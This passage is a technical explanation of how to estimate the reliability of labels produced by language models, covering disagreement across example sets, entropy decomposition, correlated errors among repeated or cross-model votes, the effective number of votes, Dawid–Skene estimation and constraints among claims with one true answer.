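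Checking this directly takes many prompts, so Wang and Xia estimate K from how well the examples cover the range of texts, which they measure with a separate text-encoding model. They tested the estimates on six commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. On four classification datasets, the uncorrected estimates were mostly 1.3 to 1.9 times the number of examples at which accuracy stopped rising. Wang and Xia caution that a plateau in accuracy does not guarantee stable label probabilities.

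Example sets that overlap may agree because they are largely the same prompt. Two sets of k examples drawn at random from a pool of N share k²/N examples on average, so two sets of four from a pool of eight share half their examples. Drawing L sets of k examples with none in common requires a pool of at least L × k, which is 20 labelled examples for five sets of four. Even sets with no overlap may be too similar if their examples are all of one kind. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) cites research suggesting that the usefulness of a set depends on its overall composition as well as on the quality of each example.

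Random draws often produce unbalanced sets. If half the pool is true, only three in eight random sets of four contain two true and two false solutions, and one in eight contains a single label. The model may then label the same solution differently because one set contained more true examples than another. Giving every set the same proportions of true and false examples, whether balanced or realistic, removes this source of disagreement. But if nine in ten of the solutions to be marked are true, balanced examples misrepresent the data and may push doubtful items towards "false".

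Example sets can also disagree because of the order of their examples. Suppose a model returns "true" whenever the true examples come last and "false" whenever the false ones do. With one random order per set, the sets will disagree even though their content makes no difference. To separate the two effects, a user can put each set into several orders and average the results within the set before comparing sets. *Delta-KNN* tested all 24 orders of its four examples, but this is impractical for larger sets, since eight examples have 40,320 orders. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) uses five shuffled versions of each prompt and adds up the label probabilities. Shuffling alone is the easiest option for a user who has only one set of labelled examples, but it cannot detect a problem with the set's content.

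### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A model can be uncertain about an item because each set leaves it undecided or because different sets lead it to different answers. Entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier for votes, separates the two. Let pₗ(y) be the probability of label y under set l, and let p̄(y) be its average over the L sets. Then:

- total entropy = H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) log p̄(y)
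- entropy within sets = (1/L) Σₗ H(pₗ)
- disagreement between sets = H(p̄) − (1/L) Σₗ H(pₗ)

Because p̄(y) is the average of the pₗ(y), the total can also be written as −(1/L) Σₗ Σ_y pₗ(y) log p̄(y). Subtracting the entropy within sets gives

disagreement between sets = (1/L) Σₗ Σ_y pₗ(y) log [ pₗ(y) / p̄(y) ]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the probabilities from one set are from the average. It is never negative, and it is zero for every set only if all the sets give the same probabilities. The disagreement between sets is also the mutual information between the label and the choice of set, which is how much knowing which set was used would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average.

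Two invented solutions, each with two example sets, illustrate the split. Entropy is measured in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so the maximum for two labels is 1 bit.

| Solution | "true"/"false" under set 1 | "true"/"false" under set 2 | Average | Total | Within sets | Between sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90/10 | 10/90 | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| D | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

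For C, each set alone has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the sets. C could be a solution with the right answer but the wrong working, where one set suggests that only answers count and the other that working counts too. The user should check the examples and decide which rule is intended. The proportions or order of the examples could also cause the disagreement.

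Neither set helps the model decide on item D. The solution may be illegible or ambiguous, or the maths may be too hard for the model. The item may need a stronger model, written reasoning before the label, or a person to label it.

C and D have the same total entropy and the same average probability. Votes can be misleading here. If both sets gave D a 51% probability of "true" instead of 50%, the model would return "true" under both at temperature zero. The agreement rate would be 1, although the total entropy would still be almost 1 bit. With one reply per set at a temperature of 1, half the votes would be "true" on average for both solutions, so the user could not tell C from D.

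Without token probabilities, separating the two parts requires sampling several replies per set. With only two, half of D's sets would be unanimous by chance, so the estimated entropy within sets would average 0.5 bits instead of 1. Over many sets, the missing 0.5 bits would look like disagreement between sets. With ten replies per set, the estimate averages about 0.92 bits.

### How well each part predicts errors

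Ling and colleagues tested the split on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, using five classification datasets with between 850 and 2,000 test items each. They drew four example sets of two to six examples, either at random or with every label represented. For each set, they used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations, here ten, and combined the label probabilities from all ten. Their score therefore relied on token probabilities and was not a purely external signal. (They also describe a version based on variance, for closed models.)

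They compared both parts with semantic entropy, which groups generated answers by meaning and then calculates how spread out they are. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three model sizes and both ways of drawing examples.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Within sets | Between sets | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (six emotions) | 41–59% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Financial Phrasebank (three sentiments) | 38–54% | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
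| SST-2 (two sentiments) | 86–94% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 60–85% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| AG News (four topics) | 65–84% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Disagreement between sets usually predicted errors less well than entropy within sets, which had a higher AUROC in 26 of the 30 combinations of model, dataset and drawing method. Entropy within sets also outperformed semantic entropy in 27 combinations, while disagreement between sets did so in only 18.

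The average AUROC for entropy within sets was similar for the 7B and 13B models (0.65 and 0.64) but higher for the 70B model (0.73). For disagreement between sets, the average rose with each increase in model size, from 0.58 to 0.61 to 0.64. Including every label in the examples raised the average for entropy within sets from 0.66 to 0.70, but raised the average for disagreement between sets only from 0.61 to 0.62.

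Individual results varied a lot. On SST-2 with random examples, the 13B model had an AUROC of 0.82 for disagreement between sets and 0.68 for entropy within sets. When the examples covered both labels, the figures were 0.64 and 0.84. Four sets per item are few for measuring disagreement, which may partly explain both this instability and the overall weakness.

The comparison suggests that disagreement between example sets is less informative than the model's uncertainty within each set. Varying the examples may still help, because the within-set entropy is itself an average over four sets. Ling and colleagues do not report an AUROC for total entropy, the quantity closest to ordinary vote counting.

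The quality of the examples affects the disagreement score most. For Llama 2 13B on Emotion, Ling and colleagues replaced the random examples with sentences from CoLA, which are labeled for grammar instead of emotion. The AUROC for disagreement between sets fell from 0.585 to 0.501, no better than chance, while the AUROC for entropy within sets hardly changed (0.681 to 0.671). Even examples from the financial dataset, which concern sentiment, reduced the AUROC for disagreement to 0.541.

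Entropy within sets also detected two other problems better than disagreement between sets did. It distinguished prompts with suitable examples from prompts with CoLA examples with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for disagreement between sets. In another test, the researchers removed two of the six emotions from the permitted labels, which left some sentences with no correct label. Entropy within sets identified those sentences with an AUROC of 0.66 for the 7B model and 0.59 for the 13B model, compared with 0.57 and 0.44 for disagreement between sets.

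Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used the same split in *Uncertainty Unveiled*, with six example sets of up to 256 examples each. The table gives some of their results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on AG News and on logic puzzles about the order of five objects.

| Model and task | Examples per set | Within sets | Between sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, AG News | 4 | 0.029 | 0.098 | 87.2% |
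| 14B, AG News | 128 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 89.9% |
| 32B, AG News | 4 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 86.8% |
| 32B, AG News | 128 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 92.8% |
| 14B, logic puzzles | 10 | 0.194 | 0.112 | 63.6% |
| 14B, logic puzzles | 120 | 0.139 | 0.133 | 72.1% |
| 32B, logic puzzles | 10 | 0.102 | 0.210 | 79.6% |
| 32B, logic puzzles | 120 | 0.082 | 0.120 | 84.1% |

Label probabilities usually varied less between example sets when the sets were larger. For the 14B model on the puzzles, however, disagreement between sets rose slightly while accuracy improved. Wang and colleagues suggest that very long prompts introduce noise.

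Larger example sets may reduce disagreement on every item, but in tests of the base model Llama 3.1 8B they still left enough variation to identify errors. When the number of examples increased from 4 to 128, the AUROC of the uncertainty score rose from 0.73 to 0.84 on AG News and from 0.64 to 0.80 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. It stayed at 0.75 on SST-2.

### A dispute over names

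Researchers often distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced by learning more, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and cannot be reduced that way. Ling and colleagues call the entropy within sets epistemic because they attribute it to the model and its settings, and they call the disagreement between sets aleatoric because they attribute it to the data in the prompt. Wang and colleagues adopted the same names.

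Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, object that these names are the wrong way round. Entropy within sets is the average uncertainty that remains once the examples are chosen, so changing sets does not remove it. Disagreement between sets is the average amount by which fixing a set reduces the uncertainty, which makes it the epistemic part by the usual definitions. They argue that the distinction depends on what one can change. A coin toss counts as random to a spectator, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better.

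This argument is convincing for the definitions, and it changes how to read the score. Under the original names, a user who sees high "aleatoric" uncertainty may dismiss an item as too noisy to label, when a clearer instruction or better examples could settle it. High "epistemic" uncertainty may lead the user to search for better examples even though the model is undecided under every set tried. Even this uncertainty can shrink, as it did for Qwen2.5 32B on AG News when the example sets grew.

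The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are easy to confuse, even for specialists. When Ling and colleagues compare Llama 2 13B with OPT-13B, they give Llama's AUROC on Emotion as 0.68 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.59 for epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of their main results. "Within sets" and "between sets" are safer labels because they describe the calculation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also propose choosing, for each question, the examples that reduce entropy the most. This is risky when labelling without an answer key. Solution C has the same entropy under both sets, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either, although one makes the model favour "true" and the other "false". If one set made the model 99% sure of the wrong label, anyone following the rule would choose that set. Choosing examples that reduce uncertainty in the right direction requires knowing what the task is.

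### Who labels the examples

All the labelled examples in these experiments came from datasets with existing labels, which the researchers treated as correct. Those labels are not perfect; in one prompt that Ling and colleagues print, the sentence "i am feeling outraged it shows everywhere" has the label "fear". But the labels did not come from the model under test, so the prompts did not include that model's errors.

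Someone without ground truth needs another source for the example labels. Using the same model to label them is easy but undermines the test. Suppose the model wrongly accepts solutions that add the new rolls to the rolls sold. It will label such solutions "true" in the pool, and every set that includes one will contain the same mistake. All five sets may then lead the model to label the solution ending in 28 "true", giving an agreement rate of 1. Although the sets contain different solutions, this agreement comes partly from the labeling error they share.

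Labelling each set in a separate run or with a different instruction would remove some random errors, but not mistakes the model makes consistently. Having a different model label the sets would help only if it made different mistakes.

The safest option is for a person to label a small pool. Twenty solutions provide five separate sets of four, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a pool of the same size. The person can also choose solutions that show how to label doubtful cases, such as right answers with wrong working. But twenty examples will not cover every kind of mistake pupils make. If the whole pool lacks a rule and the model fills the gap the same way each time, the labels will not disagree across sets.

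The examples can also be unlabelled. Cheng and colleagues put unlabelled items in the prompt beside the one they wanted to classify, asked the model to label them all, and used only its answer for the item of interest. They repeated this with different sets of other items and averaged the probabilities. Across five datasets, calibration error fell sharply as they averaged over more sets, while the quality of the labels improved less.

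They measured that quality with the F1 score, which for each label combines the share of its uses that are correct with the share of its true cases that the model finds. Llama 3 8B scored 0.63 with ten labelled examples, 0.70 with unlabelled companions and 0.74 after averaging over several sets of companions. Llama 3 70B scored 0.80 with ten labelled examples and 0.77 with the averaged version. Leaving out the labels keeps the model's earlier mistakes out of the prompt, but the instruction alone then has to define the task. For example, unlabelled solutions cannot show whether a right answer with wrong working should count as true.

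## Why unanimous answers can be wrong

Rewording the question and changing the examples in the prompt are two ways to get several answers from a model for the same item. Agreement among those answers is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers vary more than right ones, as the consistency hypothesis assumes.

The number of labels partly determines how much wrong answers scatter. Ten guesses among six kinds of mistake will seldom all be the same, but when the only labels are "true" and "false", all wrong answers about the same item match.

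### What ten independent votes would prove

Suppose each vote is right with probability a, whether the solution is true or false. Suppose also that the votes on a solution are independent once its correct label is fixed. If k of the N votes are "true", those votes have probability aᵏ(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵏ for a true solution and (1 − a)ᵏaᴺ⁻ᵏ for a false one. Let π be the share of all solutions that are true. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that this one is true:

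P(true | votes) / P(false | votes) = [π / (1 − π)] × [a / (1 − a)]^(2k − N)

The exponent, 2k − N, is the number of "true" votes minus the number of "false" votes. If half of the solutions are true and each vote is right 80% of the time, each increase of 1 in this difference multiplies the odds that a solution is true by 4.

| Votes for "true" and "false" | Odds that the solution is true | Probability |
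|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 8 and 2 | 4,096 to 1 | 99.98% |
| 10 and 0 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |

By this reasoning, even a narrow majority is strong evidence, and ten matching votes are close to proof. But the calculation multiplies the probabilities of the votes, which is valid only if the votes are independent.

### What dependence does to the votes

Suppose a model marks 1,000 solutions "true" or "false" under each of ten prompts. It is right under every prompt on 700 of them and wrong under every prompt on 100. On the other 200, it answers at random under each prompt. On average, each prompt gives the right answer for 80% of the solutions, as in the table above.

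With ten prompts, about 800 solutions get a unanimous label, because ten coin tosses almost never match. Of these labels, 700 are right and 100 are wrong, so unanimous labels are right 87.5% of the time. The 100 wrong ones make up half of the model's roughly 200 wrong labels. With only three prompts, a quarter of the coin-toss solutions are also unanimous, and unanimous labels are right 85.3% of the time. Ten prompts remove nearly all of those solutions from the group, so adding more would leave the same 700 right labels and 100 wrong ones.

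The correlation between votes measures this dependence. For each solution, let p be the probability that a prompt gives the right label, which here is 1, 0 or 0.5. The covariance of two votes on the same solution is the variance of p across solutions:

0.7 × 1² + 0.1 × 0² + 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.8² = 0.11

A single vote has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The correlation r is therefore 0.11 / 0.16, or about 0.69.

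With N votes, each with variance v, the variance of their average is (v / N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]. An average of n independent votes has a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

effective number of votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten votes with a correlation of 0.69 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.69), or about 1.4, independent votes. As more votes are added at the same correlation, the effective number approaches 1 / 0.69, or about 1.45. The formula comes from survey statistics, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook.

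The effective number measures how much information correlation removes, but it does not determine how far to trust a unanimous label. Model A in the table is the one just described. Model B is right under every prompt on 73.3% of solutions and under only a quarter of prompts on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one vote | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation between votes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
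| Effective number of ten votes | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy of majority labels | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy of unanimous labels | 87.5% | 98% |

Model B makes more mistakes by majority vote, but nearly all of them occur where the prompts produce some disagreement. Adding more prompts would make its unanimous labels even more reliable. The reliability of unanimous labels depends on how often the model is wrong under every prompt, which cannot be determined from a correlation alone.

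Measured correlations are often as high as in the invented example. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model rated each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. On the easier of two sets of questions, the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings under the standard prompt, doubling the ratings to twenty would raise that equivalent number from 1.116 to 1.123.

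Those ratings came from repeated runs of the same prompt. Changing the prompt between votes could lower the correlation, but the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt added less than a new family. Together, the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

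Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a less regular pattern. They gave five small open models two very different prompts, one to pick the better of two responses and the other to score each response from 1 to 5 and compare the scores. On the RewardBench dataset, the errors of one model under the two prompts were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models, but on UltraFeedback they were clearly more correlated. A large change of prompt can help as much as a change of model, but not reliably.

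### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

A user might want to give better prompts more weight in the vote. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing the correct labels. They studied a medical problem in which the answers recorded for a patient may contain errors and nobody has the true answers.

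*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the method's two alternating steps for language-model labels. Let θₘ(j | k) be the probability that annotator m gives label j when the correct label is k, and let πₖ be the share of items whose correct label is k.

1. Estimate the correct labels. For each item i, the probability that the correct label is k is proportional to πₖ × Πₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k), where zᵢₘ is the label from annotator m.
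2. Estimate the error rates. Treat those probabilities as fractional correct labels. For example, if annotator m calls 12% of the apparently true solutions "false", then θₘ(false | true) = 0.12. Update each πₖ in the same way.

The user starts from the vote shares and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. An annotator who often disagrees with labels the others agree on gets a high error rate and less influence in the next round.

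The first step multiplies the annotators' probabilities, as the table of odds did, so it also assumes that one annotator's answer gives no information about another's once the correct label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this conditional independence as the model's key assumption, and notes that the model has proved very useful for human annotators even though it simplifies reality. Different people may make different mistakes, but ten prompts to one model all use the same weights, so a missing fact or a faulty method can affect every answer.

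In the example with 1,000 solutions, the method would greatly underestimate the error rate. Suppose half of the solutions are true and the method estimates one error rate for all prompts and both labels. Every prompt gives the same label on the 100 solutions that the model always gets wrong, so the method counts those labels as correct. On the 200 coin-toss solutions, it mostly treats the majority label as correct and counts about 38% of votes as mistakes. Its estimated error rate is 0.2 × 0.38, or about 7.5%, while the actual rate is 20%.

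Zhang and Martinez saw the same bias in real data. They tested a simple model of this type in 42 combinations of language model, prompt and question set. In all 42, it underestimated the total error rate (the rate of accepting wrong answers plus the rate of rejecting right ones), with a median shortfall of 0.31. Adding a parameter for the correlation between ratings reduced the bias, but the estimate was still too low in 26 of the 42. The correction also fails as the correlation approaches 1, because identical ratings contain no information about how often they are wrong.

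Ignoring dependence between annotators can reverse the chosen label. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three annotators, two of which tend to vote together. A method that is given every annotator's exact error rates but assumes independence chooses the opposite label from a method that also accounts for the dependence.

Collecting more votes also cannot show whether the voters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose 60% of solutions are true and each vote is right 80% of the time. The votes would look the same if 40% of solutions were true and each vote were right 20% of the time. In general, swapping "true" and "false" in the correct labels turns mostly right voters into mostly wrong ones without changing any votes. Users normally assume that the voters are mostly right.

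That assumption can fail on hard items. In one condition, Zhang and Martinez withheld the reference answer, so the models had to solve each problem before judging the response. On the harder question set, all seven models accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones. Estimates based on the votes alone ranked the responses worse than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.37.

### Errors that a model repeats

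Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated mistakes are. They had a model answer each question once at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples have the same meaning as the first answer, and an inconsistent error if any sample differs. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other.

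They counted both kinds of error in nine models: Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew larger, while self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling therefore fails to detect a greater share of a larger model's mistakes.

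Next they tested how well various confidence scores detect each kind of error. They built two datasets with equal numbers of wrong answers, one in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent and one in which all were inconsistent. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Confidence score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
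| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own check of its answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy had similar results for Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and a 12B Mistral model. Across the four models and two question sets, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

A score near 0.5 follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors. If 15 samples all have the same meaning, ten more will rarely show much spread, so correct answers can hardly look more consistent than these errors. The other scores' results are more informative, especially the classifier's, because it does not rely on comparing answers. It still did worse on self-consistent errors, even after training on examples of them. So looking inside the model helps, but some repeated errors resemble correct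 answers there too.

This matters more when a larger share of a model's errors are self-consistent. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, were identical in all ten samples. The share would probably be higher for true-or-false labels, which leave much less room for variation.

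Tan and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling answers from one fixed prompt misses these errors. They did not test whether a new wording or example set would expose them.

### Whether new prompts expose repeated errors

An error may come from the prompt's wording or from what the model has learned. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that an equivalent wording corrects from errors that recur with every phrasing. If rewording the question produces the right answer, the model could already reach it without extra information. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar distinction and treats recurring errors as a separate kind of harm, because the model spreads the same false claim every time.

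*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the most striking results for rewording. The test used 500 questions about whether a number is prime and 500 about whether a US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The researchers paired each question with a wrong answer and checked whether the model's further answers contradicted it. One method repeated the original question ten times at temperature 1, and the other asked ten reworded questions at temperature 0. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each method caught.

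| Model | Primes: repeated → reworded | Senators: repeated → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% → 93.2% | 29.6% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 38.3% → 91.1% | 18.4% → 61.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 26.9% → 90.3% | 19.2% → 66.3% |

These questions may overstate how well rewording catches errors. Every number in the set was prime, and the correct answer to every senator question was no. In one example, the model wrongly answers that 3691 is not prime, but answers yes to "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" If a model answered yes to that wording for every number, rewording would catch every error on the prime questions, even if the model could not tell primes from other numbers. A fair test would need to include numbers that are not prime.

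Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo on two sets of 250 open questions with varied answers, which they checked by hand. Rewording the questions raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on the HotpotQA set and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the Natural Questions set. These gains are closer to what a user could expect. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

Later studies also found that some errors change with the wording but many do not. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), models in many cases answered a paraphrase correctly after failing the original question, though the reverse also happened. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70–85% of questions on average. That figure includes both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many errors persisted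 across paraphrases.

Repeated errors were much more common in *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), which asked models about cause and effect in sentences. On 60–75% of the questions, depending on the model, models gave the same answer to more than 70% of the paraphrases but were right on fewer than 30%. The paper suggests that these questions are ambiguous, and many do contain hedges such as "may influence". But a model that applied the wrong rule to hedged sentences would produce the same pattern. In either case, high agreement on this dataset would be a poor reason to trust a label.

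The share of repeated errors that rewording exposes appears to range from few to most, depending on the questions, so these results give no general figure. The results also come from changing the wording, not the example set. New examples may correct a misunderstanding of the task, such as whether the working counts. They are less likely to help if the model cannot do the arithmetic, or if it is judging solutions by the wrong property and the new examples fit that property too.

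### Asking a different model

Asking a model with different training can also help reveal repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors overlap little between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) likewise found that whether a question draws repeated or varying errors depends on the model.

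Tan and colleagues used this to improve the classifier they had trained on the first model's activations. They ran the question and the first model's answer through a second model, trained another classifier on that model's activations, and combined the two scores. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Larger second models helped more than small ones. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to the second model's activations. If the user relies on the second classifier alone, it doesn't need the activations of the model being checked. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier trained on Llama 3.1 70B's activations scored 0.874 by itself and 0.879 in combination.

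A user who has only the models' answers can compare the two models directly. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) takes a weighted average of the disagreement among the first model's answers and the disagreement between those answers and a second model's. The second model has to be good enough at the task. In *SAC3*, checking GPT-3.5-turbo against Guanaco 33B worked better than rewording alone on HotpotQA (AUROC 0.880 vs. 0.813) but worse on Natural Questions (0.727 vs. 0.772). On the senator questions, the second models often refused to answer.

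The figure of 9.6% may make other models seem more independent than they are. Llama 3.1 70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5 14B and may answer many of the questions correctly. The definition is also strict, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in 14 samples out of 15 does not count. Finally, the questions were open-ended, and two wrong models can give different answers to those, whereas they always agree on a true-or-false question.

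Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models.

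The figures of 60% and 9.6% are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a second model is wrong on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then shares only 18% of the first model's errors, and requiring the same answer in every sample would reduce that further. For someone deciding whether to trust a label, the overlap across all the first model's errors matters more, but it depends heavily on how good the second model is.

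Kohli measured how reliable labels are when models agree. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people served as ground truth. On 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas equally accurate models voting independently would have been right on 99.99%. Agreement still helped to rank labels by reliability, because the models' majority label was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one model dissented.

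The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when all nine models were given a different wording, the label options in reverse order or a higher temperature. It fell to 1.94 when they reasoned first. Kohli did not test different example sets, which might have a different effect. Dawid and Skene's method was 70.7% accurate, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%. Some of the correlation may come from doubtful items, since ten human labels per item counted as only about 5.8. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as 2.7.

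Newer and more accurate models have shown even higher correlations. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. As accuracy rises, easy errors disappear first, and those that remain may be ones that most models make.

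Adding weaker models makes the votes more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. The strongest models' errors in the study had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. A group of six strong and five small models had an effective number of 3.8 independent votes, yet its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

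Votes across models have worked better on some reasoning problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose one of 12 candidate solutions written by Qwen3-235B. On all seven benchmarks, this beat choosing the solution with Qwen's most common answer, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors, and also measures a minimum level of shared error that consensus cannot remove.

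The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. A maths problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models are less likely to reach the same number by chance. For the baker problem, a user could ask two models how many rolls she has instead of asking whether 28 is correct. If both work out 28 on their own, they have probably made the same mistake, whereas two models that both say "true" to 28 may have made unrelated ones.

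## Groups of claims with one true answer

If a model makes the same mistake on an item under every prompt, its answers to that item alone won't reveal the mistake. But its labels on related items may still contradict each other. For example, it may label two solutions to the baker problem as true when one ends in 16 and the other in 28. What we can infer from a contradiction depends on exactly which labels cannot all be correct.

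### Five constraints

Two claims can receive four combinations of labels. The table shows which ones each constraint rules out.

| Constraint | Example | Both true | One true, one false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most one true | Two pupils' solutions, ending in 16 and 28 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Exactly one true | The two options of an exam question with one correct option | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
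| A claim and its negation | "She has 16 rolls" and "She does not have 16 rolls" | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| A better than B, B better than A | "Solution A is clearer than B" and "Solution B is clearer than A" | forbidden | allowed | allowed only if ties can occur |
| Equivalent answers | Two solutions that both end in 28 | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

The first two constraints differ in whether the correct answer is sure to be among the candidates. A multiple-choice exam question has exactly one correct option. Four pupils who give different numbers for the baker problem may all be wrong, so their solutions support only "at most one true". Of the 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four claims true or false, "at most one true" allows five and "exactly one true" allows four. A set of claims about the same question, exactly one of which is correct, is called a one-true-answer group.

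The smallest such group is a claim and its negation. The wording, rather than the choice of candidates, guarantees that exactly one of them is true. This holds for any claim that is definitely true or false, as long as the negation is true whenever the claim is false. "She has 28 rolls" is not the negation of "She has 16 rolls", because both would be false if she had 6.

If two solutions are equally clear, the claims "A is clearer than B" and "B is clearer than A" are both false, and a user who insists on labeling one of them "true" will record a preference that does not exist.

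The last constraint requires labels to match, whereas the others require them to differ. Whether it applies depends on what the labels mean. Two solutions with the final answer 16 must share a label if only the answer counts. If the working counts too, one may be correctly labeled "true" and the other "false".

### From a constraint to a confidence score

Suppose four claims form a one-true-answer group and a model judges each claim in a separate prompt. It accepts a correct claim (marks it true) with probability 0.8 and an incorrect one with probability 0.2, and its verdicts are independent. If the user looks at one accepted claim and ignores the other three, the chance that it is correct is

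(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 57%

Now suppose that the model rejected the other three claims. Two things could have happened:

- It accepted the correct claim and rejected all three wrong ones, with probability 0.8 × 0.8³ = 0.4096.
- It rejected the correct claim, accepted one of the three wrong ones and rejected the other two, with probability 0.2 × 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.0768.

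The chance that the accepted claim is correct is therefore 0.4096 / (0.4096 + 0.0768), or 84%. The extra 27 points come from the model's verdicts on the rival claims, since its verdict on the accepted claim is the same in both calculations.

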